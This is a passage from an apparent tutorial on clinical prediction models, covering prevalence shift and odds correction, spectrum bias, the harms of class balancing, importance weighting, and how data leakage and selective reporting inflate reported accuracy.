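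Pneumonia causes shadows on X-rays, so predicting pneumonia from a shadow is an anticausal task. In the invented dataset of X-rays, a shadow appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others. Half the patients in the dataset have pneumonia, so a shadow implies a risk of 89%. At a hospital where one patient in ten has pneumonia, the same rates imply a risk of 47%, so a model trained on the dataset would overestimate the risk there unless it was adjusted for the lower prevalence.

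For images, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change the biopsy result, which comes from the tissue, so predicting that result from the photograph is an anticausal task. The edit might change a dermatologist's rating of the photograph as "suspicious", so predicting that rating is a causal task. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify because the radiologist may also have seen blood tests. Health-record models often use both causes and effects of the outcome as inputs. In a sepsis model, old age raises the risk of sepsis and fever results from it, so neither correction is exact.

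Castro and colleagues distinguish five kinds of dataset shift in medical imaging. Their scheme separates the patient's anatomy from the image of it, because a new scanner changes only the image.

| Shift | What differs | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | The patients, in a causal task | Age, diet, ethnicity | Often none needed, if the training data cover the new patients |
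| Annotation | How people label the same image | Trainees instead of senior radiologists | Relabel some or all of the data |
| Prevalence | How common the disease is, in an anticausal task | More cases in the study than in the clinic | Correct the odds or reweight the cases |
| Manifestation | How the disease affects the body | The same disease produces different lesions | None without strong assumptions |
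| Acquisition | How the image is made | Scanner, resolution, contrast | Standardise or harmonise the images |

How a study selects its patients can have the same effects. Dermatologists biopsy only lesions that look suspicious, so a dataset of biopsied lesions doesn't represent lesions in general. If selection depends on the diagnosis alone, the result is a prevalence shift. If it depends on both the image and the diagnosis, it can create associations that don't exist among patients in general, and these are much harder to remove.

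### Correcting predictions for a new prevalence

A difference in prevalence alone can greatly change the PPV, as in the sepsis example. Suppose a model's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. In a group of 1,000 patients with a prevalence of 50%, the model flags 450 of the 500 with the disease and 50 of the 500 without it, so its PPV is 90%. At a prevalence of 2%, it flags 18 of the 20 patients with the disease and 98 of the 980 without it, so its PPV is 18/116, or about 15.5%.

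Predicted risks need a matching correction, which follows from Bayes' rule. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it. If π is the prevalence in the training data, then

P(y = 1 | x) / P(y = 0 | x) = [P(x | y = 1) / P(x | y = 0)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the inputs are among patients with the disease than among those without it. In a prevalence shift, the likelihood ratio stays the same and only the second factor changes. For a new prevalence π′, therefore,

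new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of cases and non-cases predicts a risk of 80% for a patient at a hospital where the prevalence is 2%. The predicted odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds of being a case are 1 in the training data and 0.02/0.98 = 1/49 at the hospital, so the corrected odds are 4 × 1/49 = 4/49, which is a risk of about 7.5%. The correction keeps patients in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. But the alert threshold has to be adjusted too, because a threshold of 50% on the balanced scale corresponds to a true risk of only 2%.

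The new prevalence may come from local records or from an epidemiological study. Developers can also estimate it from unlabelled patients. If the model with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags 11.6% of patients at the new hospital, the prevalence there is

(0.116 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 2%

where 0.1 is the share of healthy patients that the model flags.

Both calculations assume that patients with the disease look the same at the two sites, and that patients without it do too. Suppose the X-ray model moves to a general practice where the prevalence is 2% and most pneumonia is mild, so only 40% of cases show a shadow. Even with the exact prevalence, the correction gives a patient with a shadow a risk of 14% when the true risk is 7.5%, and a patient with clear lungs a risk of 0.5% when the true risk is 1.3%.

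### Case–control sampling and spectrum bias

Researchers who study a rare disease often use case–control sampling, in which they recruit patients known to have the disease and, separately, people known not to. This provides enough cases at a reasonable cost, but because the researchers choose the prevalence themselves, they cannot measure PPV or absolute risk directly. The odds correction would solve that problem if the two groups were typical, but often they are not. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter, warns that separate sampling tends to select people whose disease status is more clear-cut than it is in clinical practice.

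This distortion is called spectrum bias. Sensitivity rises because severe cases produce strong signs, and specificity rises because healthy volunteers have no other illness that could be mistaken for the disease. Doctors rarely need help telling these two groups apart.

Tseng, Shelly-Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum bias in algorithms derived by artificial intelligence*, measured the effect in models that detect severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of one of the heart's valves, from an electrocardiogram (ECG). They used data on 258,607 Mayo Clinic patients whose hearts had also been examined by ultrasound. One neural network learned to separate severe stenosis from everything else, including mild and moderate stenosis. The other learned from an easier dataset that left out mild and moderate stenosis and several other valve diseases. These are the AUROCs:

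| Trained on | Tested on all patients | Tested on the easier dataset |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| The easier dataset | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Someone who compared only the two headline AUROCs, 0.91 and 0.87, would choose the model that was slightly worse for real patients. Dataset size did not explain the gap, because the AUROC was still 0.87 when the researchers cut the full dataset to the size of the easier one.

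On the full range of patients, the sensitivity of the model trained on the easier dataset hardly changed (84% to 83%), but its specificity fell from 84% to 73%. At the 2.5% prevalence in the full test set, that would cut the PPV from about 12% to 7%. Mild and moderate stenosis cannot explain the whole drop in specificity. Patients with these conditions made up less than a tenth of those without severe stenosis, so flagging every one of them would have lowered specificity only to 76%. The model must also have produced more false positives among patients with other valve diseases.

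Sensitivity depends on the mix of cases too. *External assessment of an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for aortic stenosis detection* describes a related model for detecting moderate and severe stenosis, which missed 17% of severe cases and 32% of moderate ones. Its sensitivity would be 83% in a clinic with only severe cases but about 72% in one where three-quarters of cases were moderate and the rest severe. A hospital can do this calculation for its own patients if a study reports sensitivity separately for each level of severity.

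*Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006) examined how study design affected reported accuracy in 487 studies of medical tests. It measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls had a ratio 4.9 times as high as other studies. That is about the difference between a test with 80% sensitivity and specificity (a ratio of 16) and one with 90% (a ratio of 81). However, the confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3, so these studies alone cannot establish the size or even the direction of the effect. The evidence is firmer for studies that did not enrol patients consecutively, whose ratio was 1.5 times as high (1.0 to 2.1).

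*A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found consistent evidence that case–control designs and disease severity affect measured accuracy. Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, found that sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence in eight (35%) of the meta-analyses they examined. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common. They attributed these effects to differences in the patients rather than to prevalence itself. For example, a specialist clinic has more patients with the disease, and those without it are more likely to have a similar condition.

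The odds correction cannot undo spectrum bias, because this bias changes the likelihood ratio. The best safeguard is to enrol consecutive patients whom doctors suspect of having the disease, before anyone knows who has it.

### Artificial class balancing

Many developers deliberately change the prevalence in their training data. If 1% of patients have a disease, a model that declares everyone healthy is 99% accurate and useless, and a model trained on such data may give hardly anyone a risk above 50%. Balancing is meant to make the model pay more attention to the rare class. There are three common methods:

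- Random undersampling deletes patients without the condition until the two classes are the same size.
- Random oversampling duplicates patients with the condition.
- SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) invents new patients with the condition.

SMOTE picks a real case, x₁, and one of the cases most similar to it, x₂, and places a new case at a random point between them:

x_new = x₁ + u(x₂ − x₁), with u between 0 and 1

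If one septic patient has a temperature of 38.5 °C and a heart rate of 110, and another has 39.5 °C and 130, then interpolating halfway between them (u = 0.5) gives a synthetic patient with 39.0 °C and 120. Those values are plausible, but the same formula can produce a value of 0.5 for diabetes when the only valid values are 0 and 1. Developers should split the data first and balance only the training set, because copies made before the split can end up in the test set.

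van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested all three methods on data from 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary, of whom 20% had cancer. They used logistic regression, with and without a penalty on large weights. The AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.80 whether or not they balanced the data. With a threshold of 50%, the unbalanced models had a sensitivity of about 30% and a specificity of 96%. Balancing changed these to roughly 72% and 76%, which looks like a large improvement for a cancer test. But lowering the threshold of the unbalanced models to 19%, the share of cancers in the training data, had much the same effect.

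The balanced models also greatly overestimated the risk of cancer. The calibration intercept measures this error on the log-odds scale, where zero is ideal and a negative value means that predictions are too high. It was about 0.05 without balancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. The prevalence formula predicts this result almost exactly, since the log odds of cancer in the training data are −1.44. If surgeons had referred every woman with a predicted risk above 30% under the balanced models, the harm from unnecessary referrals would have outweighed the benefit of the cancers found.

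The same study simulated 24 combinations of sample size, number of inputs and prevalence, with 2,000 runs of each. Balancing never raised the median AUROC, and undersampling often reduced it, especially when cases were scarce. With 2,500 patients and a prevalence of 1%, undersampling keeps about 25 cases and 25 non-cases and discards the other 2,450 patients.

Logistic regression might be a special case, so Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) tested six algorithms in 18 simulated scenarios in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. Balancing generally led the models to overestimate risks, but its effect on ranking depended on the algorithm. The table shows the median AUROC for four of the algorithms when 2% of patients had the outcome. The highest achievable value was 0.85.

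| Algorithm | No balancing | Undersampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

This is the best evidence for balancing. Undersampling greatly improved the support vector machine, which fits a boundary between the two classes, and helped the random forest, which averages many decision trees, but neither did better than logistic regression on the original data. The simulated data had only eight inputs, which probably suited a simple formula like logistic regression. When Carriero and colleagues repeated the comparison on real intensive care records, every balancing method led to overestimated risks, and the random forest trained without balancing had the best AUROC.

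Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, extended the test to ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients in all and prevalences from 1.9% to 34.9%. The median change in AUROC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. The Brier score, or average squared loss, worsened by 0.029 to 0.080. In a dataset on undiagnosed diabetes, undersampling left the AUROC of an XGBoost model at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. Predicting a 4% risk for every participant would have given a Brier score below 0.04.

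Undersampling clearly improved one model's ranking as measured by AUROC, which rose from 0.88 to 0.91 for a random forest trained on millions of measurements to predict low blood sugar in intensive care. However, the model's Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118, and a ranking measure that gives more weight to the rare cases fell from 0.22 to 0.19. Andersen and colleagues tested only equal class sizes, so milder balancing, such as one case to every four non-cases, might do less harm.

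Developers can correct the overestimation that balancing causes, so overestimation alone is not a decisive argument against balancing. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024) did so in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, using a formula for models trained on artificially balanced data. Calibration generally improved and the AUROC stayed the same. Random deletion or duplication satisfies the assumption behind the odds correction, because it changes how many patients are in each class but not what they are like. SMOTE violates this assumption because it adds synthetic patients who differ from real ones.

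Balancing can also make predictions too extreme, and an overall shift in the odds cannot correct this. The calibration slope, which should be 1, falls below 1 when high predicted risks are too high and low ones are too low. In Carriero and colleagues' simulations with an outcome frequency of 2%, the median slope for XGBoost fell from 0.84 to 0.22 after SMOTE, and their recalibration did not change it.

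Developers should therefore start with the original data and adjust the threshold instead. A threshold of 10%, for example, means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. Balancing is worth trying if an algorithm ranks patients poorly without it, or if a dataset has so many healthy patients that training on all of them is impractical. After balancing, developers have to correct the predicted risks and check them on a sample of patients with the real prevalence.

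### Importance weighting

When the training data contain the right kinds of patients in the wrong proportions, developers can give each patient a weight instead of deleting or inventing patients. If p(x) is how common a kind of patient is in the training data and q(x) is how common it is where the model will be used, the weight is

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

Multiplying each patient's loss by this weight gives the average loss for the new population, because p(x) cancels out:

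Σ p(x) w(x) L(x) = Σ q(x) L(x)

Suppose 80% of 1,000 patients in a dataset are under 65, compared with 40% at the hospital that plans to use the model. Younger patients get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and older ones 0.6/0.2 = 3. If the model's average loss is 0.05 for younger patients and 0.15 for older ones, the plain average is 0.07. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.15 = 0.11, the loss the hospital should expect.

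These weights are valid for covariate shift, where the risk for a given kind of patient is the same in both places. Developers can use them in testing, as here, or in training. In training they help mainly when a model is too simple to fit both groups well. According to Castro and colleagues, a model that already fits both groups needs no correction. For prevalence shift, the weights are q(y)/p(y). To adapt balanced data to a prevalence of 2%, developers give each case a weight of 0.04 and each non-case a weight of 1.96.

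Weighting has a cost in precision, which the effective sample size shows:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the age example the effective sample size is 500, so the 1,000 weighted patients provide about as much information as 500 patients drawn from the hospital itself. It shrinks quickly as the groups overlap less. Suppose only ten of the 1,000 patients are over 85, and the model is for a geriatric ward where half the patients are over 85. Each of the ten gets a weight of 50, and the effective sample size falls to about 40. One mislabelled patient among the ten could change the measured error rate by five percentage points.

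If the dataset has no patients over 85, reweighting cannot make it represent them. The software will still produce a weighted average, but that average describes only the younger patients. Castro and colleagues likewise note that a model's performance is not guaranteed on kinds of patients missing from its training data.

### Testing for a shift before use

A hospital can look for a shift before it switches a model on, using recent records of its own patients. The simplest check compares each input's average, spread and share of missing values with those in the training data. This can reveal, for example, a laboratory that reports glucose in different units. But it examines one input at a time, so it can miss a change in how inputs combine. It also produces false alarms, since testing 40 inputs at the usual 5% level will flag about two by chance.

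A more thorough check is to mix the two sets of records and train a second model to tell which source each patient came from. If its AUROC on held-back patients is close to 0.5, it has found no difference. If the AUROC is high, the inputs it relies on show where the two sets differ. Zech and colleagues in effect ran this test in their pneumonia study, where a network identified the hospital behind almost every chest X-ray. The second model's output can also be used to calculate importance weights, because the odds that a patient came from the new hospital are proportional to q(x)/p(x).

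Other methods check one patient at a time. For instance, a network trained to compress and rebuild chest X-rays will usually rebuild an unfamiliar kind of image badly, and the software can then withhold its prediction.

A detected shift does not always mean that the model has become less accurate. With enough records, these tests will detect a difference of a tenth of a degree between two brands of thermometer, or a change in an input that the model ignores. Even a large shift can be harmless. In the smoking example, the share of smokers falls from a half to an eighth, which any test would detect, but every predicted risk stays correct. The average squared loss falls from 0.055 to 0.028 because more people have a low and predictable risk. The AUROC falls from 0.68 to 0.65 because the people are now more alike and harder to rank.

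A model can also become less accurate even though its inputs look the same. If a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis, patients' temperatures and heart rates stay as they were, but the model's predictions no longer match the diagnoses. Tests of the inputs alone cannot detect this concept shift, so the hospital has to compare the predictions with the recorded outcomes of its own patients.

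## Splitting the data without leaking answers

Even with suitable data, developers need a fair test, which treats each test patient as a new patient. Leakage makes the test unfair by giving the model information during development or testing that would be unavailable when making a real prediction. It can come from inputs recorded after the time of prediction, or from how developers split and prepare the data.

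Two rules prevent most of this. The split must imitate the real prediction, so whatever will be new when the model is in use must also be new in the test. And every step that learns from data must learn from the training part alone. If *A* stands for the whole development procedure, then

f = A(training data)

R̂ = average loss of f on the test data

*A* includes filling in missing values, choosing inputs, balancing classes and tuning, as well as fitting the weights. If any of these steps uses the test data, R̂ no longer estimates the error on new patients and is usually too low.

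Many published studies have broken these rules. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) cites a 2023 survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found 294 papers in 17 scientific fields in which leakage had invalidated the results. By mid-2024, their running list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts cover only known cases, so they don't show what share of all papers have leakage.

### Splitting by recording or by patient

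Datta and Miranda Soberanis, who found the hidden recruitment waves in a Parkinson's blood dataset, also measured leakage in two datasets of voice recordings. One contains 195 recordings from 32 people, 24 of them with Parkinson's disease. If developers randomly split the recordings into training and test sets, almost everyone has recordings in both. A person's recordings sound alike and share a label, so a model can score well by recognising voices.

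The AUROC was 0.892 when the researchers split the data by recording and 0.780 when they kept each person's recordings together, but the two tests also differed in other ways, such as how they weighted the classes. When the researchers changed only the grouping, the AUROC fell from 0.892 to 0.693. About half of the model's apparent skill above chance therefore depended on having the same people in the training and test data.

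The 95% confidence interval for this drop is wide, from 0.087 to 0.330, because only eight people in the dataset do not have Parkinson's and every comparison behind the AUROC involves one of them. More recordings of the same eight people would hardly narrow it. When the researchers averaged the AUROCs of separate test folds instead of pooling all the predictions, the interval widened to between −0.021 and 0.371, because some folds contained only one or two people without the disease.

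The other voice dataset has 5,875 recordings made at home by 42 people with Parkinson's, about 140 each. The task is to predict a score for the severity of the disease. The researchers measured performance with R-squared, which compares the model's squared errors with those from predicting the average score, ȳ, for everyone:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here *y* is a true score and *ŷ* a predicted one. A perfect model has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average score has an R² of 0. Splitting by recording gave an R² of 0.105, and splitting by person gave −0.037, so the recordings did not help predict scores for new people. The most influential input was age, which differs between people but hardly changes between one person's recordings. A random forest, which is a more flexible model, did worse on new people (−0.483), so the formula's simplicity did not explain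 the poor result.

Medical images can also leak answers when images from one patient appear in both the training and test sets. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites an experiment on brain scans by Yağış and colleagues, in which randomly assigning individual slices to the two sets inflated accuracy by 29% to 55% across four datasets. Photographs of a patient's two eyes can be divided between the sets in the same way. Maleki and colleagues cut 110 slides of lung cancer into 200 patches each and found that putting patches from the same patient in both sets raised the F1 score by 21.8%.

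A few ordinary measurements in a health record can identify a patient. Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies*, examined a dataset of 29,083 chest X-rays from 10,479 patients, with eight diagnoses as labels. Each X-ray had 11 values from the patient's record, such as age and heart rate. All of a patient's X-rays had the same values and labels, even if they were taken years apart, so the values effectively identified the patient. A model that used only these values had an average AUROC of 0.960 when the researchers split the data by X-ray and 0.592 when they split it by patient.

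The researchers also built a lookup table that did no learning and only copied the label of a training X-ray with the same 11 values. On the split by X-ray, it scored 0.788 on F2, a version of the F1 score that gives more weight to sensitivity, while the best model scored 0.791. Methods based on decision trees, which can memorise exact combinations of values, far outperformed logistic regression on the split by X-ray but did slightly worse on the split by patient.

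### When a patient-level split still misleads

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise developers to decide first whether the model will be used on new patients, in new hospitals or with new devices. A model for new hospitals needs to be tested on hospitals that contributed no training data.

In *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization*, Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026) used 159 gait measurements to distinguish 65 people with Parkinson's from 68 controls. They kept each participant on one side of every split and fitted every step on the training part alone, and the model reached an AUROC of 0.882. But one site had contributed only patients, 49 of them, and another had contributed only controls, also 49. A model given only each participant's site reached 0.955.

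Only the third site, in Seattle, had both groups. Among its 35 participants, the gait model's AUROC was 0.668, with a confidence interval from 0.477 to 0.836, so the model may have been no better than chance. Each test used new participants from sites that were also in the training data, and a patient-level split does not remove a batch effect between sites.

### Choosing inputs before splitting

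The blood dataset has one sample per person, so splitting it by patient is automatic. The danger is that it has 22,277 gene probes for only 59 people. Even if none of the probes were related to Parkinson's, about 5% of them, or 1,100, would differ between patients and controls at the usual level of statistical significance. If developers pick the 50 probes that differ most across all 59 people, those differences will also be present in the test set, because the people in it helped determine which probes were picked. A model trained on those probes will then appear to work. Picking the probes from the training set alone prevents this, because chance differences found there will not recur in the test set.

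Datta and Miranda Soberanis compared these two procedures on the real data, ranking the probes by how strongly they differed between patients and controls. The AUROC was 0.998 when they chose 50 probes using everyone's data, but 0.711 when they chose 50 anew within each training fold.

Ranking the probes by how much they varied, without using the diagnoses, did not inflate the AUROC, which was 0.502 when the ranking used everyone's data and 0.518 when it was done inside the folds. This is weak evidence that such filtering is safe, because the model performed at chance either way. In a related run with 1,000 probes, training had set every weight to zero, so the predictions did not depend on the probes and a leak could not have improved them. Filtering without labels is still probably much safer than filtering with them, because the diagnoses don't affect which probes are kept.

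The drop from 0.998 to 0.711 has a confidence interval from 0.096 to 0.477. In five-fold cross-validation, each test fold contains about eight patients and four controls, which makes only 32 pairs, so ranking one more pair correctly changes that fold's AUROC by 0.03. The folds are also less informative than they seem, because any two training sets share three-quarters of their patients. The researchers therefore used a standard correction for the variance of an average over *J* folds:

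variance = s² (1/J + n_test / n_train)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the fold scores. For five folds repeated three times, the bracket is 1/15 + 1/4 = 0.32, compared with 0.07 if the folds were independent. The interval becomes more than twice as wide. Many papers omit the correction. Roth checked ordinary 95% intervals from cross-validation against large held-back samples and found that they contained the held-back result only 55% of the time.

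### Oversampling and augmentation before splitting

When developers oversample before splitting the data, copies of one patient can end up in both the training and test sets. Suppose each rare case appears five times and a random fifth of all rows becomes the test set. A copy in the test set then has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) of having another copy in the training set. The leak is less obvious with SMOTE, because a synthetic training case may lie halfway between a training patient and a test patient.

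Maleki and colleagues tested these errors in controlled comparisons. Each pair of models differed only in whether the step came before or after the split, or in whether one patient's images could appear on both sides of the split.

| Error | Task | Apparent gain in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversampling before the split | Recurrence of head and neck cancer | 71.2% |
| Image augmentation before the split | Type of lung cancer | 46.0% |
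| One patient's patches on both sides | Type of lung cancer | 21.8% |
| Input selection before the split | Survival in head and neck cancer | 5.0% |

Augmentation makes altered copies of images, for example by rotating them, so it leaks in the same way as oversampling. The head and neck results are averages over 100 repetitions on data from 137 patients. The lung results come from single training runs, so repeating them could give different results.

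Published studies have made the same mistakes. *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020) reports an attempt to reproduce eleven studies on predicting preterm birth. The researchers came close to the published results only when they oversampled before splitting the data. Doing this with SMOTE gave an AUROC of 0.95 on supposedly held-out data. Somón Sánchez and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Class-Dependent Hybrid Data Augmentation for Multiclass Migraine Classification under Severe Class Imbalance*, re-ran two studies that had reported accuracies of up to 99.7% for seven types of migraine. Without the leak, the best of the earlier models had an average F1 score of 0.803. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, so leakage does not explain the whole gap.

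### Tuning on the test data

A test set also leaks when developers use it to choose between models. Suppose ten models all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and a small test set measures each with a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are independent, the highest score will average about 0.78. Models tested on the same patients tend to have similar errors, so the overestimate is usually smaller.

Roth measured this effect on 2,047 general-purpose datasets, running a leaky and a clean version of the same procedure on each. Choosing the best of ten models by test score gave an AUROC 0.040 higher, on average, than picking one at random, and a higher result in 92% of the datasets. Part of that gain is real, because some models were better than others.

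A random seed is the number that determines the chance steps in training. No seed is better than another for future patients, so any gain from picking the best-scoring seed is luck. For random forests, reporting the best of ten seeds raised the AUROC by 0.016, and reporting the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. In a separate experiment, picking the best seed added 0.137 with 50 rows of data but only 0.007 with 5,000.

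Somón Sánchez and Gutiérrez-Naranjo prevented one leak by keeping their synthetic patients out of the test folds. But they appear to have introduced another by choosing each model's settings based on scores from the same five folds they used for their reported results, so their best F1 score of 0.914 is probably somewhat too high.

### Random splits of time-ordered data

Suppose a hospital introduces a better sepsis treatment in 2024 and its developers have records from 2020 to 2025. A random split puts some patients from 2025 in the training set and some from early 2024 in the test set. The model then learns how the new treatment changes outcomes before it is tested on the first patients to receive it. A model trained at the end of 2023 would have had no data on the treatment. Developers can avoid this leak by training on earlier patients and testing on later ones, while still keeping all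 of a patient's records on one side of the split.

Roth found that random splits raised the AUROC by an average of 0.023 compared with time-ordered splits across 14 datasets with real timestamps, after accounting for training set size. The effect was positive in only eight of the 14. The largest increases came from data on subjects such as credit card fraud and electricity prices, so the average is a poor guide to the effect in hospital data.

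Recorded dates can also be unreliable. MIMIC, the public database behind the X-ray study, shifts each patient's dates by a different amount to protect privacy, so sorting patients by recorded date puts them in almost random order. Bui and colleagues had to estimate the real years from other information in the database.

### Nested, grouped cross-validation

A single test set wastes data when there are few patients. Nested, grouped cross-validation uses every patient for testing while keeping tuning and testing apart. "Nested" means that the model is tuned in an inner round of cross-validation, and "grouped" means that all of a patient's records stay in the same fold.

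1. Decide what will be new when the model is in use. The steps below assume that it is the patient. For new hospitals, divide the data by hospital instead.
2. Divide the patients, not their records, into five outer folds with similar shares of the condition. Check that no patient identifier appears in two folds.
3. Set one outer fold aside as the test fold.
4. Divide the remaining patients into three inner folds, again by patient.
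5. For each candidate setting, fit the whole procedure on two inner folds and score it on the third, rotating until each has served once. The procedure includes filling gaps, scaling, choosing inputs and any balancing. Leave the scored fold unbalanced.
6. Pick the setting with the best average score, and use the inner folds to choose the alert threshold too.
7. Refit the whole procedure with that setting on all the patients outside the test fold.
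8. Predict the test fold once, and store the predictions.
9. Repeat steps 3 to 8 for the other outer folds, then calculate performance from the stored predictions. For the confidence interval, resample patients rather than records.
10. Build the final model by running steps 4 to 7 on all the patients.

With ten candidate settings, this takes 5 × (3 × 10 + 1) = 155 model fits before the final model. The result applies to the whole procedure rather than one fixed model, because each outer fold may lead to different settings and inputs.

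Grouping records by patient matters in the inner folds too. If a patient's records fall in both the training and validation parts of an inner split, tuning favours settings that help the model memorise patients. Bui and colleagues saw this in their X-ray data, where tuning on leaky folds kept selecting the deepest decision trees. If the outer folds have no such leakage, the final score will not be inflated by it, but the model may be worse than it could have been.

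Repeating the procedure with different folds shows how much the result depends on how the patients were divided. Datta and Miranda Soberanis found that shuffling the rows before calling GroupKFold, a function in the widely used scikit-learn software library, does not change which people share a fold. Ten shuffles of the voice data gave ten identical divisions. Developers who average such repeats will underestimate the uncertainty.

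### Is some leakage harmless?

Scaling inputs using the whole dataset made almost no difference in Roth's experiments, although textbooks warn against it. Scaling subtracts each input's average and divides by its standard deviation, so a scaler fitted to everyone technically uses data from the test patients. The table shows the average rise in AUROC from three errors at different sample sizes.

| Rows of data | Scaling on all data | Choosing a model on the test set | Oversampling before the split |
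|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.115 | 0.247 |
| 200 | 0.002 | 0.068 | 0.177 |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.053 | 0.069 |
| 10,000 | 0.000 | 0.039 | not measured |

An average over 2,000 rows barely changes when the test rows are left out, and it contains no labels. Roth therefore argues that teaching emphasizes most the leak that matters least.

This conclusion is convincing for ordinary tables with one row per person. Half of Roth's datasets had more than 1,900 rows, and a typical one had 18 inputs. Clinical datasets often have fewer patients, more inputs and several records per patient. Choosing inputs using all the data added almost nothing to the AUROC when there were few inputs, but it added an average of 0.018 when there was more than one input for every ten rows. In the blood dataset, which has 378 inputs per person, the same error added 0.287.

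Even having the same patients in the training and test sets can have little effect on the score. Bui and colleagues took the labels from each X-ray's own report, so a patient's X-rays could have different labels and recognising the patient no longer revealed the answer. Splitting by X-ray instead of by patient then raised the F2 score only from 0.373 to 0.394.

A score that stays the same after duplicates are removed can still be misleading. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, found that 28.8% of the test images in a popular collection of brain scans had a near-copy in the training set. When they removed these images, the best model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy in each class, stayed at 0.950. However, 192 of the 201 test images that the researchers could trace to a patient came from someone who was also in the training set.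 A model given only file properties, such as image dimensions and file size, separated scans with and without tumours with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. The duplicates may have had no effect on the score because these other faults already made the test so easy.

Developers have no good reason to tolerate any of these leaks, because fitting each step inside the training part takes little extra work, and they cannot know that a leak was harmless until they have run the analysis without it. Readers of a finished study can be more selective about which leaks they object to. Scaling on all the data rarely discredits a result, but having the same patients in the training and test parts, choosing inputs by outcome or oversampling before the split often does.

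### Selective reporting

Researchers can follow every rule and still mislead readers if they run many analyses and publish only the best result. This is another way of tuning on the test data, and nobody can detect it from the published result alone.

Selective reporting leaves traces across many papers. Researchers extracted 306,888 AUROC values from 96,986 medical abstracts in a copy of the PubMed database downloaded in July 2022. About 214,000 of the values were results, and the rest were limits of confidence intervals. If researchers reported whatever they found, the distribution of results should be smooth. Instead, clearly too many results fell just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Some textbooks and papers call AUROCs above these values "acceptable", "excellent" and "outstanding", although the cut-offs have no scientific basis.

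Journals that prefer impressive results could explain part of this pattern. However, a similar jump above 0.8 appeared in *PLOS ONE*, which does not select papers for impact, so authors' choices probably play a part. The data do not show which papers are affected, and the extraction covered only abstracts, where authors tend to put their best figures.

Researchers can also choose the performance measure that makes their model look best. When Roth compared two algorithms on 100 datasets using six common measures, which algorithm did better depended on the measure in 31% of the datasets. The best protection is for researchers to publish their analysis plan in advance, including the main measure, and to report how many models they tried.

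### Warning signs and the shuffled-label test

The most obvious warning sign of leakage is an AUROC close to 1 on a task that doctors find hard. Another is a paper that reports the number of images or recordings but not the number of patients. If a disease is rare but makes up exactly half of the test set, the researchers may have balanced the data before splitting it. A flexible model that far outperforms a simple one may have memorised patients. Developers with access to the data can try a lookup table, or compare the model's performance on patients who appear in the training set with its performance on those who don't.

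A more systematic check is to shuffle the outcome labels at random among patients, which breaks the real link between patients and outcomes, and then rerun the entire procedure from the raw data. Developers repeat this at least 100 times. Without a leak, the average AUROC should be about 0.5. It will be higher if developers chose the inputs using all the data, because the selection step will find probes that happen to match the shuffled labels in the test patients too.

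Developers must give all of a patient's records the same shuffled label. If they shuffle record by record instead, recognising a patient no longer helps the model predict the label, and the test will not detect patients who appear in both the training and test sets.

| Leak | Average AUROC with shuffled labels |
|---|---|
| Inputs chosen by outcome on all the data | Above 0.5 |
| Oversampling before the split | Above 0.5 if the model can memorise cases |
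| A patient's records on both sides | Above 0.5 if the model can recognise patients |
| Best of many models chosen on the test set | Above 0.5 |
| Inputs recorded too late | About 0.5 (missed) |
| Diagnosis linked to the hospital | About 0.5 (missed) |
| Later patients used to predict earlier ones | About 0.5 (missed) |

The test misses the last three because shuffling the labels breaks the link that the model uses. A billing code written after death predicts the real death labels but not the shuffled ones. The test also misses a patient who appears under two identifiers, since each identifier gets its own shuffled label.

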